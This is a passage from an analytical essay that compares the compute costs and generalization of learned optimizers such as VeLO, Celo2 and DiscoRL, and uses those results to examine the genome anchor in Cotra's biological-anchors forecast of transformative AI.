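| μLO | 103 GPU-hours | Image classifiers 8,192 units wide | Tuned Adam with μP, by average rank | Roughly |
| Recombined old gradients | 0.87 GPU-hours | Small language model, 100,000 steps | Untuned Adam, which also trained some layers | Roughly |
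| Lion | 3,000 TPU-days | Language model with 7.5 billion weights | Tuned AdamW, on image models | No: TPU time, program search |
| AutoML-Zero | 1.2 million CPU core-hours | Larger images, after retuning | Tuned two-layer network | No: CPU time |
| Unsupervised rule | 100,000 CPU worker-hours | Networks with 11 layers or 10,000 units per layer | Variational autoencoder | No: CPU time |
| LPG | 16 TPU cores for 24 hours | Atari games | A2C, on a few games | No: TPU time, includes play |
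| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours | New games and larger agents | Best existing algorithms, on some benchmarks | No: TPU time, includes play |

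## What these results imply for evolution-based forecasts of AI

Learned optimizers are also evidence about a much larger search, the search for a learner as capable as a person. Some forecasts use evolution to estimate how much computation that search would take. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a widely cited estimate of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, which roughly means a model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast.

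### The genome anchor

The report uses each of several biological quantities, called anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched over small genomes that build large brains, which is easier than searching over the brains themselves. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and Cotra counts each byte as one parameter. An ordinary neural network that computes as much as a brain would have around 300 trillion parameters, 400,000 times as many.

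The other main quantity is the effective horizon, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. If a change makes an animal a better learner, the improvement may take much of the animal's lifetime to show. Cotra therefore assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years of the model's experienced time, with an average of about five.

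The estimate multiplies the model's speed by the length of a test and the number of tests:

$$10^{16}\ \tfrac{\text{operations}}{\text{second}} \times 1.6\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \times 1.9\times10^{9}\ \text{tests} \approx 3\times10^{33}\ \text{operations}$$

The result is Cotra's median, about ten billion times the computation that trained GPT-3. The number of tests used here, about 2.5 per parameter, was calculated backwards from that median. Cotra instead extrapolates from how much more data ordinary networks need as they grow.

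| Hypothesis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes by age 32, adjusted upward | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tests | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tests | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tests | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution: what all animal brains computed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
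| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra put low weight on the genome partly because she thought it unlikely that researchers could quickly design a system in which so few parameters control so much computation. She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the genome's size only limits how much of an ordinary network's training has to use long tests.

She also worked out a smaller case, a mouse-like learner, which would also need 750 million parameters because mice have about as much DNA as humans. If the anchor were right, training one to master a new video game in an hour would have cost about \$2.25 million in 2020, compared with \$200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had trained such a learner, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor. That evidence is now more than six years old. GPT-3 could already pick up simple tasks from examples in its prompt,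 but it had more than 200 times as many trained parameters as the genome has bytes.

The forecast also assumes that the genome anchor's requirement halves every three years as algorithms improve, falling to about $3\times10^{30}$ operations by 2100. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later analysis by Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Faster growth makes every anchor's total affordable sooner, but it doesn't show which anchor is right.

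### From learned optimizers to the forecast

An argument from learned optimizers to the genome anchor would need four premises:

1. Evolution found a compact learner that works in situations its ancestors never met.
2. An artificial outer loop could find one too.
3. The number of parameters and the length of a test determine roughly how much computation the search needs.
4. Learned optimizers are a small case of the same kind of search, so their results are evidence about the larger one.

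Cotra's chapter on the biological anchors discusses meta-learning in general but never mentions learned optimizers. In the kind of meta-learning she describes, ordinary training produces a model that then learns new skills through its own internal processing. A learned optimizer is closer to the genome than such a model in one way, because a few numbers control the training of a large network whose weights start out random.

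This weakens one of her objections. She doubted that researchers could soon build systems that perform millions of operations per parameter each second, given that ordinary networks perform at most a hundred or so per run. Celo2 performs more than two billion operations per learned parameter at every step when it trains the 1.3-billion-weight language model. So compact rules can control very large computations, at least when people supply everything else.

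### Does a small rule generalize better?

The table compares some learned optimizers with the genome, counting each byte of the genome as one parameter, as Cotra does. The figure for VeLO covers only its LSTM, whose 512 inputs and 512 units require about 2.1 million weights. The 256 tiny networks that Moudgil and colleagues describe would add only about 50,000 more.

| Rule | Learned numbers | How many times larger the genome is |
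|---|---|---|
| 197-parameter rule | 197 | 3.8 million |
| Celo2 | 313 | 2.4 million |
| Celo | about 37,000 | 20,000 |
| VeLO | at least 2.1 million | at most 360 |

By this count VeLO is by far the closest to the genome, but Celo2, which has less than a six-thousandth as many parameters as VeLO, transferred better to the largest language model. Size is a poor guide in biology too, since mice and humans have genomes of about the same length. The genome also contains instructions for the rest of the body, and Cotra notes that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction concerns the brain.

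Some evidence suggests that compactness itself helps a learned rule generalize. When Moudgil and colleagues enlarged Celo2-base beyond 8 units per layer, it did slightly worse on a language model it hadn't trained on. A larger rule has more room to fit the specifics of its training tasks. Metz and colleagues' small rule did better when they enlarged its hidden layer, but they tested it on the same task they had trained it on.

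Steven Byrnes similarly argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the genome, at less than a gigabyte, is too small to fill a brain with knowledge, so evolution could improve human understanding only by improving learning. AutoML-Zero showed the same effect on a small scale, since its search needed many practice tasks to produce programs that learn. This supports the idea that a search over compact rules can favor general ones, though the Celo2 evidence is a difference of about 0.05 in loss on one model.

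### What evolution had to find

A learned optimizer such as Celo2 receives the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the loss. Synapses don't receive that information, so evolution had to produce a way to work out which connections contributed to a success. It also had to produce the layout of the brain and the internal rewards that guide what an animal learns. People supplied all three for VeLO and Celo2, as backpropagation, a network architecture and a loss function.

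AutoML-Zero had to discover more of the learner than the other searches did, and it found only small networks and learning methods that researchers already knew. The searches that produced useful rules started with most of the learner in place, so their success is weak evidence about what a search can produce when it starts with almost nothing.

Byrnes instead compares the genome to the whole program that engineers write to train a model, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison because engineers do what it did. On this view, Celo2's 313 numbers are a small part of the artificial "genome", and people wrote the rest.

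Other differences favor the artificial search. Cotra points out that ecology determined how many animals were alive at once, and that survival is a very noisy measure of how well an animal learns. Engineers can run fewer candidates and score them with less noise. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation than animal brains perform in one second, and it learned to do far more than the first animals with neurons could. The outer loops in this field have other advantages over evolution, such as being able to return to an earlier saved version, which the VeLO team did when training diverged. Evolution's total computation is therefore a poor guide to the minimum an artificial search would need, even if that search had to find just as much.

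### How many tests does a search need?

The genome anchor assumes that the number of tests grows with the number of parameters much as it does for ordinary networks. Learned optimizers allow a rough check of this assumption.

| Search | Learned parameters | Practice runs per parameter | Source of the outer gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | 313 | about 400 | Persistent evolution strategies |
| Rule that recombines old gradients | 37,389 | about 0.001 | Backpropagation through 20 steps |
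| Genome anchor | 750 million | about 2.5 | Not specified |

The figure for each learned rule is its total number of practice steps divided by the length of a run. The two figures differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, although both rules stayed stable in runs far longer than their practice runs. Neither team looked for the smallest number of runs that would work, and the two rules have very different structures, so the table doesn't give a better ratio for the forecast. It does show that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how many tests a search needs.

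Much of the difference comes from estimating the outer gradient. Backpropagation tends to fail over long runs. Evolution strategies need, in the simplest case, about one pair of runs per parameter to reduce the noise in a single outer step to the size of the gradient. For 750 million parameters, that is 1.5 billion runs for one step, which is most of the anchor's total budget. Celo2's outer loop took 100,000 steps, though each was noisier than the step described here.

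So the genome anchor seems to need gradients as informative as backpropagation's over tests that last years, which no system described here has achieved. Cotra herself warned that a search over genome-like designs might not be able to use gradients and might then need many more tests. At Celo2's ratio of runs to parameters, the median would rise from $3\times10^{33}$ to about $5\times10^{35}$ operations. A search that could use short segments might need far fewer operations than the original figure.

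### Seconds and lifetimes

Celo2's average practice run lasted about two seconds and its longest about six. At VeLO's lowest time limit, even a run of 200,000 steps would take four seconds. A network with a few thousand weights has no experienced time to compare with a person's, so it means little that five years is about 80 million times as long as two seconds. It is more useful to ask how far beyond the length of its practice runs a rule still works.

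Cotra lists this kind of transfer as one reason the true horizon might be shorter than a generation. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic on short sums, for example, might handle sums of any length. Celo2 worked on runs 25 times as long as its longest practice run, and the rule that recombines old gradients worked on runs more than 600 times as long as its own. If a general learner transferred to tasks 600 times as long as those it practiced on, three-day tests could replace five-year tests, and the median would fall to about $5\times10^{30}$ operations.

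There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Celo2 was designed to receive no information about elapsed time and to follow a hand-written schedule, so part of that transfer came from people. The late part of a long training run also resembles the earlier part, with the same kind of data and the same loss, whereas a child learns to talk, then to read, then to learn from books. A test that stopped after three days would never reach those later stages. Learned optimizers show that short tests can produce rules for longer runs of the same activity, but they provide little evidence about skills that build on each other for years.

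Long tests also make a search slow. Suppose a search took as many outer steps as Celo2's, each step waited for one complete five-year test, and the models ran a thousand times faster than people. Each test would take almost two days, and the whole search would take 500 years. Updating the learner partway through each test, as Celo2's method does, would shorten the search. But each practice task in Celo2's search still went through about 8,000 runs in sequence, which would take 40 years at almost two days each. Running more tests at once could shorten this further.

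Byrnes bases one of his main arguments on this problem. He expects early versions of a human-like learning algorithm to take weeks or months to show whether they work. He argues that an automated search would get too little information at that speed to design a new algorithm, and that programmers would do better by studying each result and making changes themselves. Learned optimizers avoid the problem only because their practice runs are short. ELO's saved states let Celo2 practice on much later stages of training, but someone still has to run the early stages first.

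### How large an improvement the forecast needs

Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubts that people could design such a learner by hand. Her examples show that AI systems in 2020 were far less efficient. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played 7,000 years, while professional players train for a few years. If "a few" means four, AlphaStar needed about 100,000 times as much practice as a professional, and OpenAI's system needed about 1,750 times as much. Some of the gap comes from what people already know when they start playing.

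On small tasks, VeLO typically needed a quarter as many steps as Adam with a constant learning rate, but its advantage shrank or vanished against better baselines. Celo2 matched Muon. These gains are useful in engineering, but they are tiny compared with a thousandfold or larger gap.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the searches, because they were scored on reaching low loss after a set number of steps, not on learning from less data. DiscoRL is more relevant to the forecast, since its outer loop rewarded agents for playing well. But its agents took 20 to 200 million steps in each game. If each step covers four frames, as is common on Atari, that is about 15 to 150 days of continuous play, whereas Cotra's test allowed one hour. None of the learned rules described here shows, even on a small scale, a human-like ability to learn from little data, which is the ability that matters most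 to the genome anchor.

### Where the published positions disagree

Metz and colleagues expect learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of machine learning as compute and data grow. They argue from the history of machine learning, in which learned methods have repeatedly beaten hand-designed ones, rather than from evolution. Their factor of 100 million applies only to small training runs, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute a search like evolution's would need.

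As further support, they cite automated searches for network architectures. Byrnes instead classifies those searches as adjusting a few settings in something people designed. Both sides agree that such searches work, but they disagree about how much of the design a search must do before it counts as designing the learner.

Byrnes also gives a reason to expect people to keep that job. Automated design suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. But learning algorithms, he argues, are slow to test and based on a few simple principles. He discusses meta-learning papers as a group without naming a learned optimizer, but several results fit his account. People could write Lion in three lines once they had removed its useless steps, and Celo2 improved when its designers left fewer choices to the search.

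Other results fit Byrnes's claims less well. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no effort to design a learning algorithm from scratch had led to state-of-the-art results. Disco57 has since scored higher on Atari than any earlier human-designed rule, although it had trained on those games and people had given it a value function. Byrnes also predicted that a learner found by search would run far more slowly than one that people understood, perhaps by orders of magnitude. VeLO's update is much slower than plain gradient descent, but it would have added only about 2% to the time of each PaLM training step. The rest of the step runs on code that people wrote, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about the speed of a learner that came entirely from search.

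Quintin Pope and Eliezer Yudkowsky object to other arguments from evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope addresses the claim that AI training will produce an inner learner that suddenly improves much faster than the training process itself, as human culture outpaced evolution. He argues that this happened in humans for reasons specific to evolution. If he is right, the success of evolution's inner learner is weaker evidence about what other outer loops will produce. But his argument is about how fast capabilities change, and learned optimizers have not shown such a change in either direction.

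*Biological Anchors* covers Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra over the estimate itself. Yudkowsky argues that evolution and engineers reach their results so differently that the resources one used are a poor basis for estimating what the other will need. Learned optimizers give this objection some support within a single field. VeLO's search used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, but Celo2's search produced the rule that worked on larger models.

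Results since VeLO give mixed support to the prediction by Metz and colleagues. VeLO set its own step sizes and schedule, while Celo2 left both to people and transferred better as a result. In reinforcement learning, however, DiscoRL learned parts of the algorithm that people had always written. Moudgil and colleagues still describe learned rules as a way to improve optimizers by adding data and compute, but they deliberately kept Celo2's meta-training small. Their results therefore don't show how much a learned optimizer would improve with more meta-training, which a forecaster would need to know.
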